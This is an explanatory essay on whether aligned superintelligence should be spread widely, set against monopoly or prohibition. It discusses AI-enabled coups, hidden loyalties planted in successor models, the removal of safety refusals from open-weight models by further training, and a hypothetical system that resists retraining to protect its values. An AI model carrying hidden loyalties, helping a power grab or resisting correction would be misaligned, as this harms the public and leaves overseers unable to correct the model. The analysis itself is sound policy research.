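# Spreading aligned superintelligence among many actors as an alternative to monopoly and prohibition

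## What is broad diffusion of superintelligence, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Under broad diffusion of superintelligence, many independent people, companies or governments would each control an AI system close to the best in existence. Advocates propose it as an alternative to monopoly, in which one holder or one tightly bound group controls superintelligence, and to prohibition, a ban on building it. Much of the debate starts from the optimistic assumption that engineers will learn to make such systems do what their owners want, and is about who should then control them.

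Superintelligence means an AI system far better than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks, including inventing new technology. Nobody has built one. A holder is any person, company or state that can direct such a system for its own purposes.

Software is easy to copy, so whoever holds one AI system in effect holds a workforce. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, estimates the size of that workforce. It takes a forecast that the largest AI company will have computing power of about 10²³ arithmetic operations per second by 2030, and divides this by the 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second that researchers attribute to a human brain. If AI systems use computation as efficiently as brains do, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion of them. Machines can work all 8,760 hours of the year, against about 1,800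 for an average American worker, so these systems would be equivalent to between 5 million and 50 billion people. The world's research and development today occupies the equivalent of some 20 million full-time staff. The low estimate is a quarter of that number, and the high estimate is 2,500 times it. Davidson and colleagues lean towards the high end, but the estimates differ by a factor of ten thousand because the brain's computing power is so uncertain.

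### Aligned to whom?

An "aligned" system, in the common sense used here, reliably follows its holder's intentions. A "value-aligned" system instead acts on broadly good values, even when its holder orders otherwise.

Davidson and colleagues sketch a case in which the difference matters. As tension with a rival power rises, a country's military buys AI-controlled robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots should obey him as commander-in-chief, and the pressure to deploy quickly is immense. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out an illegal order. If he orders them to surround the parliament and they comply, nothing has gone wrong from an engineer's point of view, since they understood the command and did what their commander wanted. The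 robots are aligned in the first sense, but that doesn't settle who gives the orders or what limits apply to those orders.

Value alignment is one possible reply, and at least one company, Anthropic, is attempting something like it. In January 2026 it published a long statement of how it wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have traditionally needed, and to refuse to help with them even when the request comes from Anthropic itself. But it also forbids Claude to undermine the company's ability to oversee and correct its models, so Anthropic keeps final authority on that point. The statement doesn't prove that training produces the behavior Anthropic wants.

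Even a perfect version would only replace the question of who gives the orders with the question of who chooses the values. That choice is contentious, and it is also hard because laws, instructions and ordinary morality conflict. Davidson and colleagues ask what a system should do in a constitutional crisis, when the authorities disagree about what is legal. A system that knows less about surrounding events than a human official would is also easier to fool.

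### The fear of monopoly

Rulers have always needed soldiers to march, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. Davidson and colleagues note that soldiers often refuse to help with coups. They also cite the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973, when the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department resigned rather than fire the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. A third official fired him, but the refusals did Nixon serious political damage, and he left office within a year.

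Loyal AI would remove this dependence. If machines do the work of soldiers, officials and workers, a ruler no longer needs those people to cooperate, and strikes and civil disobedience lose their force. Someone who took power with human help could afterwards replace the helpers with AI, whereas even dictators have so far needed people to carry out their orders.

Robots in the army are the most obvious route to such a seizure of power, but Davidson and colleagues describe others. The head of an AI company could have AI staff build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to their successors until some of them controlled weapons. Or a few people could keep superhuman skill at hacking, strategy and weapons design to themselves, and use it to take over military systems that others had deployed. They might not need to take over many, since past coups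 have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the other forces from intervening.

If this happened in the country that led the world in AI, the new rulers' power might extend beyond its borders. A country far enough ahead could outgrow all the others or invent weapons they could not match, and its rulers could use AI systems to preserve their power indefinitely. Davidson and colleagues add that outside powers could still prevent the rulers from holding power permanently if they controlled only one state, which matters a great deal for diffusion.

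Davidson and colleagues describe what the technology would permit, not how many leaders would want to seize a country, and they expect strong public pressure for military and government systems to obey the law. They hold that the risk exists whether or not alignment succeeds, because a leader might unwittingly attempt a coup with systems that later turned on him. Solving alignment would not remove the risk, since it would make a leader's AI army dependable. On their account, competition alone would not remove it either. A single leading project makes the danger much worse, but executives or officials could abuse their position even if several companies were equally advanced. Their remedies therefore include rules on use, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing capabilities among several independent parties, which is a limited form of diffusion.

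Some people conclude that nobody should ever build superintelligence, aligned or not. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that ordinary people have reason to fear aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system at least as capable as humans across the board) almost as much as the unaligned kind. The writer added in the comments that an army with spears or guns still depends on morale and can mutiny, while an army of aligned AGIs can't. The writer recommended building specialised tools, such as programs that predict how proteins fold, which make human workers more capable and leave the choice of goals to people.

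Public calls for a ban more often rest on the fear of losing control of the technology. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, wants a prohibition because he expects that no one will be able to control superintelligence, and Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* (2026) warns of systems vastly more capable than humans. A convincing demonstration that alignment works would largely answer Browne's concern, but it would not address the worry in the LessWrong post and might make that worry more pressing.

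### The diffusion answer and its four premises

Supporters of diffusion can accept the dependence argument and still reject the ban. They can argue that if the danger is one party commanding a tireless, loyal workforce while everyone else has none, then everyone else should have one too. One commenter on the LessWrong post argued that Google could build an AGI that does only what Google wants, but another firm could sell one that does whatever the customer wants, and customers would buy that. Some supporters would limit diffusion to a group of vetted companies and governments, while others favour open weights, where a model's parameters are published so that anyone with enough hardware can run and modify it.

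Whatever the version, the answer needs four premises.

1. **Systems stay aligned when they pass to many holders.** A method that works in one careful laboratory has to go on working for buyers who are hurried, short of money or inclined to tamper. If it fails, diffusion multiplies the number of places where a system could escape human control.

2. **Diffusion happens before one lead becomes unassailable.** The main threat to this premise is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so that progress feeds on itself. A developer a few months ahead might then pull further ahead every week, and whatever the others received would already be out of date.

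3. **The holders check one another.** Possession is not enough for this. Holders have to notice an attempt at domination, be willing to resist it, and be able to act together in time. They must also refrain from dividing the world among themselves.

4. **Defenses withstand the worst holder.** Among many holders some will be reckless or murderous, and the rest have to survive what those few do with their systems. Because people would keep the systems for decades, what counts is the yearly hazard, the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given year.

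A sceptic in the same LessWrong discussion doubted most of these. The sceptic expected that somebody will eventually build a misaligned system, that one sudden gain in capability will upset any balance, and that small groups or individuals will be able to make AGI at most ten years after states and large corporations can. At that point, the sceptic argued, many of the arguments from balance stop applying. The ten-year figure is a guess with no calculation behind it. The prediction about small groups is the most awkward for supporters of wide diffusion, because if it is right, the safeguard fails when their own goal is reached.

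The reason is the difference between premises 3 and 4. The prospect of united opposition may deter a holder who wants to rule, because he has something to lose. It does little to deter one who wants to cause mass death and expects to die too, or one who is about to cause a disaster by accident. Adding holders plausibly makes domination harder, since a would-be ruler has more rivals to overcome, but it also raises the chance of including someone dangerous. The premises also conflict on timing, since premise 2 favours distributing systems early, before anyone's lead is decisive, while premise 4 favours waiting until the defenses exist.

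Value alignment would ease some of this. If every system refused to help with a massacre or a coup, premises 3 and 4 would matter less. But the holders would then have much less control over their systems than the word "holder" suggests, and much would depend on whether any of them could remove the refusals.

### Balance of power and the advantage of attack

Scholars of international relations have long studied the problems behind premises 3 and 4, because states also have no common ruler to protect them from one another. In a balance of power, if one party tries to dominate, the others can stop it. Between 1792 and 1815 France fought a series of European coalitions, the last of which defeated Napoleon at Waterloo.

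The balance held in the end, but it did not prevent war. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes how the French government in 1799 mainly wanted to keep what it already had, but attacked anyway in the hope that rapid and decisive defeats would break up the coalition against it. The paper uses the case to illustrate the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe.

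Coalitions also need time to form. In 1870 Napoleon III wrongly thought he had plenty of time to bring Austria into his war with Prussia. Jervis concludes that when wars are quick, states have to recruit allies in advance, and the system tends to harden into two camps. If superintelligent systems could win a conflict in days, a world with hundreds of holders might also split into two blocs, or have no time to resist at all.

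Whether attacks succeed quickly depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how much it costs to attack successfully compared with what it costs to prevent or survive the attack. Jervis suggested measuring it by asking whether it takes more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, some analysts thought that missiles costing $20,000 had given defenders the advantage over tanks costing half a million, though later studies left the matter unsettled. Jervis separately considered whether a state with a given set of forces does better to strike first or to wait. When defense is cheap, arms races settle down because each side can answer a build-up with a smaller one. A large advantage from striking first is most dangerous in a crisis, because it gives a state that only fears a war a reason to start it.

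The First World War shows how much depends on what leaders believe about the balance between attack and defense. Bismarck's short, decisive wars had persuaded European statesmen that attack had the advantage. In 1914 both sides thought that whoever moved first could disrupt the enemy's mobilisation, which pushed them towards war. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defense an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis argues that if the armies had known this beforehand, they would have rushed to their own trenches. Britain and France expected the defense to dominate the next war as well, until the German invasion of 1940 showed what mechanised armies could do. Since professional soldiers with decades of evidence misjudged the balance twice in thirty years, confident claims about it for a technology that nobody has yet built deserve some suspicion, whichever side makes them.

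Jervis also asked whether weapons for defense look different from weapons for attack. Where they do, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours, and a neighbour that starts buying weapons for attack gives warning of its plans. This distinction is hard to apply to superintelligence, because a system able to design a vaccine could probably design a pathogen too. Others therefore can't infer anything about a rival's intentions merely from its having such a system.

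Supporters of diffusion may find the case of nuclear weapons encouraging. No defense can stop a large nuclear attack, but the attacker would face destruction in return. Jervis treats this as equivalent to a defensive advantage, because states can be secure without spending much and nobody gains by striking first. Deterrence of this kind requires that the victim can identify the attacker and that the attacker wants to survive. Both conditions are easier to meet with a handful of governments than with a large and changing population of private holders.

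Jervis also thought size mattered because larger actors are harder to destroy. Partly for this reason, states can risk some trust in a world without a ruler, whereas people are easy to kill. He expected a world of small states to suffer more from the lack of a ruler than a world of large ones. A dozen governments with superintelligence would still resemble the cases he drew his conclusions from, but a few million individuals with it would be closer to the people in the state of nature, whom he contrasted with states.

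## Who wants superintelligence spread widely, and what exactly would be spread?

Supporters of diffusion rarely say whether they want a dozen holders of superintelligence or several billion. The most prominent of them also run companies that sell AI, so they have a financial interest in how the public understands the idea. A recipient might get the use of a system that somebody else runs, a copy of the system's weights, ownership of the computers it runs on, or a say in decisions about it and a share of what it earns.

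### From open source to a service

OpenAI began as an attempt to prevent a monopoly. Greenspun (2023), in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*, quotes an account of a dinner at which the founders discussed whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than many independent ones. They decided that many independent systems would be safer, because they would check one another and work together against bad ones. Elon Musk therefore wanted the source code to be open, so that many people could build on it.

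In December 2015, OpenAI announced itself as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges (OpenAI, 2015). It encouraged its researchers to publish their papers and code, and promised to share any patents with the world. The announcement on its website today says that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes a more cautious ending, "as is possible safely". The press release that Conn (2015) reprinted in *OpenAI Announced* on the day of the launch has the same ending. The blogger Scott Alexander quoted the version without "safely" six days after the launch, so both wordings may date from the first week.

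*Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) quotes an interview in which the journalist Steven Levy asked Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-chairs, whether their work would empower any "Dr. Evil" who used it. Altman answered that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and he expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He was more afraid of a single, vastly more powerful AI with nothing to counteract it.

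Alexander objected that this answer assumed somebody could control the systems. A careful developer needs time to test a powerful system, but if she publishes her designs before she finishes, the most careless person in the world can run them at once, and so sets the pace for everybody. He compared the plan to stopping any one country from monopolising the atomic bomb by sending every household instructions for building one at home, with any mistake by the builder destroying the hemisphere. He agreed that openness would be sensible if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, but he doubted both.

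By June 2025 Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, had adopted a plan that meets part of this objection. His post *The Gentle Singularity* proposed solving alignment first, and only then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". By alignment he meant that systems should act towards what people collectively want over the long term. Users would have a lot of freedom within broad limits set by society. This is closer to value alignment than to obedience, because the limits would apply even to users who wanted to cross them.

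OpenAI's statements of 2026 put more weight on who holds power. In April, after an alleged arson attack on his home, Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" dynamic that makes people do crazy things. By the ring he meant the ambition to be the one who controls AGI (quoted in PC Gamer), and he proposed sharing the technology as the solution. Later that month, *Our principles* (Altman 2026) said that either a handful of companies would control superintelligence or people would hold power in a decentralised way, and that OpenAI wanted to put general AI into as many hands as possible. Altman also foresaw periods in which the company might have to give up some of this empowerment to make society more resilient. In June, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki 2026) set the goal of giving everyone on Earth a personal AGI.

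Neither of these plans promises to publish the weights of OpenAI's best models. In 2015 the founders wanted people to be able to take the technology away and build on it, but the company now mainly sells access to systems it runs itself. Altman did write in *Three Observations*, a February 2025 post, that OpenAI would probably have to give people more control than before, "including open-sourcing more", and that August the company published the weights of two models called gpt-oss, which were weaker than its best closed models. His warnings about concentration also suit him commercially. Later in 2026 he told a podcast that he worried about a few powerful companies controlling AI, and TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* reports the common belief that he meant his rival Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

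### A personal superintelligence for everyone

Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta, has made a more detailed case for spreading superintelligence widely than any other company head. In July 2025 he said that everyone should have a personal superintelligence that helps them reach their own goals. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg wants to give everyone their own personal superintelligence* quotes him contrasting this with others in the industry who want to use AI to automate all valuable work. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that in the same statement he retreated from Meta's earlier habit of releasing its models openly.

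He returned to the subject a year later, in a July 2026 newspaper article and then in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* on 10 August. People's values conflict, he argued, so no single system could be benevolent to everyone, however well its makers aligned it. An agent should therefore share the goals and values of the person using it. Safety would come from a balance of power, both among as many people and businesses as possible, each with their own agent, and among several leading labs whose models have different values. Meta would offer free versions to billions of people and auction additional computing power. It also promised a private mode in which not even Meta could see a user's information.

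Zuckerberg argued that people won't trust an agent with sensitive tasks if it works against them, so once billions of people are using and scrutinising personal superintelligence, alignment to individuals will have been solved. Social media feeds are a good counterexample. In a June 2025 post, Altman described the algorithms behind them as misaligned AI, because they are very good at keeping people scrolling but do it by exploiting a weakness that overrides what those people want in the long term. Billions of people use such feeds anyway, many of them on Meta's apps. Everyday use is also a poor test of what a system would do in a rare situation, such as a chance to seize power or a request to design a weapon.

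Meta's releases have followed the essay only in part. ICT Business reports that on the day Zuckerberg published it, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough for people to run on their own hardware. Meta made it by distillation, training it to imitate a larger model, but the release did not include the larger model's weights. In October Meta launched Muse Wonder, which it claimed could beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on some tests. According to The Irish Times' *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI ‘frontier’* (2026), it is a closed model whose best versions Meta sells directly to businesses. In August Zuckerberg had written that if labs building AI for companies and governments took the lead, the balance of power would favour large institutions over individuals.

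There are commercial reasons for both decisions. Fortune (2026) observed that Meta had struggled to keep up with rivals that did not give their models away. Meta's apps averaged 3.56 billion daily users in March 2026, which Digital Trends cites as a reason the plan to reach everyone is plausible. Meta could put an agent into apps that people already open every day.

### Making diffusion compulsory

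Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, does not expect companies to spread their technology voluntarily. He has a stake in this too, since Ethereum's main attraction is that no single company runs it. His December 2025 essay *Balance of power* argues that economies of scale increasingly let the largest organisations extend their lead over everyone else. He thinks the spread of knowledge no longer offsets this, partly because a company can now let the whole world use a product without letting anyone inspect or change it. He therefore called for governments and engineers to mandate more diffusion.

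Some of his examples are ordinary regulation. The European Union made manufacturers adopt a common charging port, and American regulators tried to ban non-compete clauses, which stop workers from taking what they know to another employer. He also suggested a tax on proprietary technology that would fall to zero for a company that shared it, for instance by open-sourcing it. Programmers can do some of this without a government. Under a copyleft licence, anyone who distributes a modified version of a program must publish the modified code. Programmers can also build tools that connect to a company's product without its permission, such as an alternative app for a social network.

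These measures would have very different effects if governments applied them to superintelligence. A ban on non-compete clauses would spread know-how among companies that can already afford to build leading models, and might allow a few more to build them. A tax on secrecy would reward a lab for publishing its best weights for anyone to use, including people it would never accept as customers. Buterin's answer to the danger of misuse is d/acc, his programme to develop defensive technology faster than offensive technology.

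### Four things to spread

Someone who only has **access to a provider's system** can use it for her own projects, which may be very valuable to her. It gives her some protection against other users, because they have nothing better, but little against the provider, which can monitor what she asks, change the model overnight or close her account. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by Chinese firms from using its models, wherever those companies operated.

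**Possession of the weights** removes most of this dependence. Nobody can recall a published model, and its holder can run it in secret and alter it at will. But the holder has only the version that the developer chose to publish, and the developer can keep the next one private. Publishing only small or old models would not achieve broad diffusion in the sense used here, even with millions of holders, because that requires systems near the best in existence.

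Weights are also of limited use without **computing power**. A good consumer graphics card performs very roughly 10¹⁴ operations per second. In the forecast that Davidson and colleagues used, the leading company would have 10²³ by 2030. Even if the same model fitted on the card, the company could run about a billion times as many copies of it, which would give it a far larger workforce.

Nobody quoted here proposes that ordinary people should own computing power on that scale. Altman came closest in a 2024 interview, when he imagined giving everyone a slice of a future model's computing capacity, which they could use, resell or donate. Zuckerberg would have labs and cloud companies own the machines but let people direct most of what runs on them. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, repeated the idea in November 2026. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang*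 (2026) quotes him saying that Zuckerberg wants every lab to spend the vast majority of its computing power on serving people and customers, not on recursive self-improvement. This would be a promise that the owners could break. Zuckerberg's auction also means the people who can pay most would direct the most machines.

People can have **a say in decisions about AI, or a share of the proceeds**, without having their own AI system. In *Our principles*, Altman wants key decisions about AI to be made democratically, and says that governments may have to consider new economic models so that everyone can share in the wealth. Altman and Pachocki also propose an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), which an AI safety researcher wrote after a discussion with Altman, argues that no party should have a monopoly on intelligence,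 including the AI itself. The essay credits America's survival to its checks and balances, since not all of its presidents were saints or geniuses. Zuckerberg's version is narrower. He has given Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for new models, and The Irish Times reports that he thinks each lab should be responsible for the safety of its own models.

| What the recipient gets | Who proposes it | What the recipient can do alone | What others can still do |
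|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a provider's system | Altman; Altman and Pachocki; Zuckerberg, for Meta | Give the system any task the provider allows | The provider can restrict, alter or withdraw it |
| Possession of the weights | OpenAI's founders, for their code; Meta, for some models; Buterin, by mandate | Run and modify the system for as long as the hardware lasts | The developer can keep newer models back |
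| Ownership of computing power | Nobody here, for individuals; Meta would let people direct machines that companies own | Decide what runs and how many copies | Chip makers can refuse to sell more; a government can seize the machines |
| A say or a share | Altman; Altman and Pachocki; Windows on Theory | Vote, go to court, spend the income | Whoever controls the systems can ignore the vote or stop the payments |

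Which of these a person should want depends on whom she fears. A subscription may be enough if she fears her neighbours, as long as the provider treats everyone alike. If she fears the provider, or a government that can give it orders, she needs her own weights and machines, or laws that the provider cannot escape. A share of the proceeds could make her rich, but it does little to protect her from a monopoly unless she also has a political say.

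### To modify or to depend

Premise 1 requires systems to stay aligned when they are given to many holders. Suppose a developer trains a system to refuse to help with mass murder and gives it to a thousand people, one of whom is a murderer. If the murderer has the weights, he can retrain the system until it no longer refuses. If he can only use the system, without the weights, the refusal may hold, but then the other 999 don't have the weights either, so they can't protect themselves if the developer alters the system or switches it off.

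The dilemma affects each sense of alignment differently. A murderer who competently retrains his copy still has a system that follows his intentions, so it has lost its value alignment but remains aligned to its holder. A clumsy holder could accidentally damage a system's obedience while trying to improve something else. Letting holders modify their systems therefore endangers everyone else in two ways, since a modified system might obey a bad person or stop obeying anyone. Zuckerberg says little about either danger in his account of alignment, which concentrates on whether agents serve their users.

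Dependence on a provider reduces the number of holders. A billion subscribers count as holders only as long as their provider lets them use the system, and in a conflict with the provider they would lose access, perhaps within minutes. For the purpose of resisting domination, a world with five providers and a billion users has about five holders, which is much closer to Jervis's small group of states than to the power for individuals that Zuckerberg describes.

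Users also cannot easily check the models they depend on. Someone who can only send requests to a model would have to detect a hidden loyalty, of the kind Davidson and colleagues feared, from its answers. Independent experts with the weights could examine the model directly, though they might also miss a well-hidden loyalty.

### How well safeguards survive in published weights

Modification would matter less if developers could build safeguards that survived further training, but so far they have had limited success. Developers usually add refusals late in training, after the model has learned the dangerous material, and modest further training can remove them. Some researchers have instead tried to make a finished model "unlearn" the material. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Zora Che, Stephen Casper and colleagues reversed the best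 of these methods within 16 steps of further training, each a small adjustment to the weights. The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts published in February 2026, says that safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove and that developers cannot recall the models after release.

The most encouraging result comes from keeping dangerous material out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered out text relevant to biological weapons before training models of 6.9 billion parameters. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on such text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) of this training, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. The filtering did not measurably harm their other abilities.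 But the models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it along with a question, as a search tool might.

Filtering might therefore make today's open models much safer. It is less promising for superintelligence, which by definition can invent new technology and so could probably rediscover much of what its makers left out. Safety would then depend on what the system is willing to do, and further training has removed that kind of safeguard most easily. Better methods may come, since filtering was itself a large advance over earlier ones.

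OpenAI assumed that some users would remove the safeguards from gpt-oss, so before release it tested whether the model would be dangerous without them. Its researchers trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. Even then it was weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of risk. This is a sensible test for a weak model, but a superintelligence would almost certainly fail it, because a copy without safeguards would still be better than any human at designing weapons.

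### Ways around the dilemma

Developers could give every system good values that no user can remove. Zuckerberg dislikes this idea, and complains that one leading model refused to help write a letter to a school's prospective parents because it considered standardised testing unethical. Forbidding only a short list of acts, such as mass killing and coups, would avoid most such disputes, and Zuckerberg accepts "important legal and safety boundaries". But with present methods, these limits work reliably only on users who don't have the model's weights. A system could in theory protect its values by resisting retraining, but it would then also resist having its mistakes corrected, which is why Anthropic forbids Claude to undermine correction. Windows on Theory also supports training guardrails into models, but denies that a model's good character can replace democratic process.

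Hardware may offer a middle way. Engineers can design a chip that keeps a model's weights encrypted, so the machine's owner can run the model without reading or changing it, or a chip that runs only models with an approved digital signature. Some data-centre chips already have an encrypted mode. In principle, a family or a small country could own such a machine outright, without a provider being able to switch it off remotely or anyone being able to retrain the model inside it.

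The protection would have to withstand an owner with unlimited time alone with the machine, and perhaps the help of another superintelligent system in breaking it. If the sealed system turns out to have a flaw, someone has to be able to replace it, and whoever can send a replacement has much of the power that the provider had before. Requiring several independent parties to approve each update would make abuse harder. If nobody can send updates, the owner is fully independent, but flawed copies can't be fixed, which is alarming when the system might be misaligned in a way its makers overlooked.

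The remaining option is to accept that customers will depend on providers, and to increase the number of providers. If one cuts off a customer or raises its prices, the customer can move to another, and the providers can watch one another. Zuckerberg supports this when he asks for several labs with different values, and it needs no new technology. But Digital Trends notes that only a few companies have the money and computing power to make notable frontier models, and cites Stanford's AI Index for the finding that industry produced more than 90% of them in 2025.

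Several companies in one country may also be less independent than they look, since one government can give orders to all of them. Zuckerberg proposes that leading American labs give the government unfinished versions of their new models, so that officials can repair weaknesses in critical systems before the public release. He wants to avoid delaying that release, but the arrangement would also give one institution early use of every leading American model. Users who feared that institution would need a provider in another country. Zuckerberg opposes restrictions on foreign open models, which helps these users, but he supports export controls on chips because they slow foreign labs down.

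## Why might many holders keep one another in check?

Suppose ten companies and governments in several countries each have an aligned system close to the best in existence, and one of these holders tries to rule the rest. Supporters of diffusion have three reasons to expect the attempt to fail. The others may ally against the aggressor. Even a weak victim may be able to do enough damage to make conquest not worthwhile. And if the others together own most of the world's computers and factories, they may be able to copy whatever the aggressor does and so keep their share.

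### Combining against the strongest

A coalition against the leader needs early warning, which is hard to get if the leader's preparations are software running in a private data centre. Each of the other holders also has to conclude that the leader will eventually threaten it, and that resisting now is better than waiting or siding with the leader. Together they must agree on how to divide the burden.

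An illustration with invented numbers shows how much depends on acting together. Let the leader have 40 of 100 units of power, and let nine others have about 6.7 each, or 60 together. Economists often model conflict with a formula that Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980 for contests such as lobbying. If the leader puts in strength *L* and its opponents put in *F*, the leader wins with probability

*L*ʳ / (*L*ʳ + *F*ʳ)

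The exponent *r* measures how decisive superior strength is. With *r* = 1, a side twice as strong as its opponent wins two times out of three. With *r* = 3, it wins eight times out of nine.

With *r* = 3, the leader's chance of winning is 64,000 / (64,000 + 216,000), or about 23%, if all nine fight together. Against any one of them alone, its chance is about 99.5%. If it attacks them one after another and loses no strength on the way, it wins all nine fights about 96% of the time. The nine hold 60% of the power in both cases, so their coordination restrains the leader, while their number alone barely reduces its chance of winning.

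Each of the nine also has a reason to let the others fight. If one stays out, the leader's chance of winning rises only from 23% to 30%, and the one that stays out uses none of its own resources. But if all nine reason like this, each will face the leader alone. Changing sides does more damage than staying out. If two of the nine join the leader, its chance of beating the other seven is 60%.

| How the conflict goes | Leader's chance, *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 | *r* = 3 |
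|---|---|---|---|
| All nine fight together | 40% | 31% | 23% |
| Two of the nine join the leader | 53% | 57% | 60% |
| The leader fights the nine one at a time and loses no strength | 25% | 78% | 96% |
| The leader fights them one at a time and loses a fifth of its remaining strength in each fight | 3% | 12% | 21% |

When *r* is 1, the leader is less likely to beat the nine separately than all together, because it has to win nine fights, each of which it could easily lose. Fighting them one at a time improves its odds only when *r* is above about 1.2. Nobody knows what *r* would be for a conflict between superintelligent systems. If the better system almost always breaks into the worse one, *r* would be high. If both sides can ruin each other whatever their strength, the formula is the wrong model, because there may be no winner.

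The example also leaves out growth. A leader that took over whatever it conquered would win about 99% of the time instead of 96%, and a leader whose advantage widened while the others were still negotiating would do better in every row.

Something like the third row happened between 230 and 221 BC, when Qin, the strongest of the seven main states of ancient China, conquered the other six one after another. They had allied against Qin several times in the previous century, but the alliances kept breaking up, partly because Qin bribed or isolated individual members. Qi, the last to fall, had stayed out of the fighting. The coalitions against Napoleon also broke up repeatedly, but they formed again, and he couldn't take over his rivals fast enough to prevent it. According to the forum post *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, some theorists expect the number of states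 in a region to fall in periods when attack has the advantage. The post adds that stronger states have seized power over weaker ones using advantages that may have been only temporary.

Superintelligent advisers might make coalitions easier to organise. Felix, who wrote the forum post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, expects such systems to verify agreements and hold their owners to them far more reliably than people deciding in the heat of the moment. The nine could then bind themselves in advance to fight together if the leader attacked any of them. But the leader could use the same tools to guarantee each of them safety in return for neutrality. Weak states have often distrusted such offers, which helped to keep coalitions together, but they would have no reason to distrust a promise the leader could not break.

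A coalition can also become the danger. In the example, the leader and any two others hold 53 units, more than the other seven holders combined, and could agree to divide the world among themselves.

### Making oppression expensive

The last row of the table shows a weaker kind of protection, in which each victim reduces the leader's remaining strength by a fifth without having to defeat it. This lowers the leader's chance of subduing all nine from 96% to 21%, and a leader that foresaw those odds might not attack.

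Felix's post and the long reply beneath it draw opposite conclusions from this kind of threat. Felix expects advanced AI to make some weapons cheap and impossible to defend against. He thinks the United States and China would have to keep the dangerous capabilities to themselves, because mutual deterrence breaks down as the number of armed parties rises. He suggests that everyone else might still live well, since machines would produce so much that a few somewhat altruistic rulers could support all of humanity with a small fraction of their wealth. These rulers could protect the arrangement by threatening to retaliate against any colleague who tried to end it. He compares them to North Korea, which the United States leaves alone because a war wouldn't be worth fighting, even though the United States would win.

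The commenter who replied rejected this almost entirely. The commenter argued that people with unlimited power have altruistic urges, but many also enjoy lording it over others, and for a lot of them that urge is much stronger. In the commenter's view, ordinary people have been safe from the powerful only when able to hurt them. Once a peasant could learn to shoot a knight dead, the mass of people mattered politically, which the commenter thought was basically why democracy exists. The commenter didn't think economic usefulness protects anyone, since a slave in a diamond mine is very useful. The commenter expected that a handful of people would never be able to defeat the strongest powers but would be able to harm them. The commenter thought this desirable, and therefore saw cheap weapons that favour the attacker as a good thing.

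George Orwell made a similar argument about weapons in 1945. He thought common people had a chance in ages when the dominant weapon was cheap and simple, like the musket, while expensive weapons favoured despots.

The history is more mixed than either of them suggests. Gunpowder armed peasants with muskets, but it also gave kings cannon that could destroy a rebellious baron's castle. Felix replied to the commenter that China had gunpowder from the ninth century and remained a monarchy for another thousand years. Its peasants did overthrow dynasties, but the winners founded new ones. He also pointed out that Canada and much of Europe have fewer guns than the United States and have arguably been more stable democracies. He argued that democracy came when industry made ordinary workers valuable to the state.

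Neither explanation is very reassuring about a monopoly, because loyal machines would remove both the economic value in Felix's explanation and the fear in the commenter's. Felix accepted part of the criticism, admitting that he had given too little weight to rulers who actively want bad outcomes.

A weapon alone isn't enough to deter an oppressor. If the oppressor would gain *G* by subduing a holder and expects damage *D* in return with probability *p*, the threat works when *p* × *D* is greater than *G*. Small holders have an advantage here because an oppressor gains little by subduing them, only 6.7 units each in the example. But if the leader's defenses would stop four out of five retaliatory strikes, a small holder would have to threaten more than 33 units of damage, most of what the leader owns, to protect its 6.7.

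The threat of retaliation also has to survive a surprise attack, and the leader has to believe that the victim would carry it out. The second condition is hard to meet because a holder that has already lost gains nothing by retaliating and may be punished further. A machine that retaliated automatically would make the threat believable, but it would sometimes retaliate by mistake.

The commenter's distinction between harming the powerful and defeating them holds only if the weapons fall within a narrow range. They must do more damage than an oppressor will accept but no more than society can survive, even when someone uses them for no political reason. The commenter's own examples suggest that this range is hard to hit. Bioweapons are slow, and drone swarms can stop other drone swarms, so a terrorist cell could not defeat an army. But if the army can stop the swarm, it has little to fear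 from a peasant with one either. A weapon that the army could not stop would give the peasant real power over his rulers, but it would give the same power to a lone attacker who wanted mass death.

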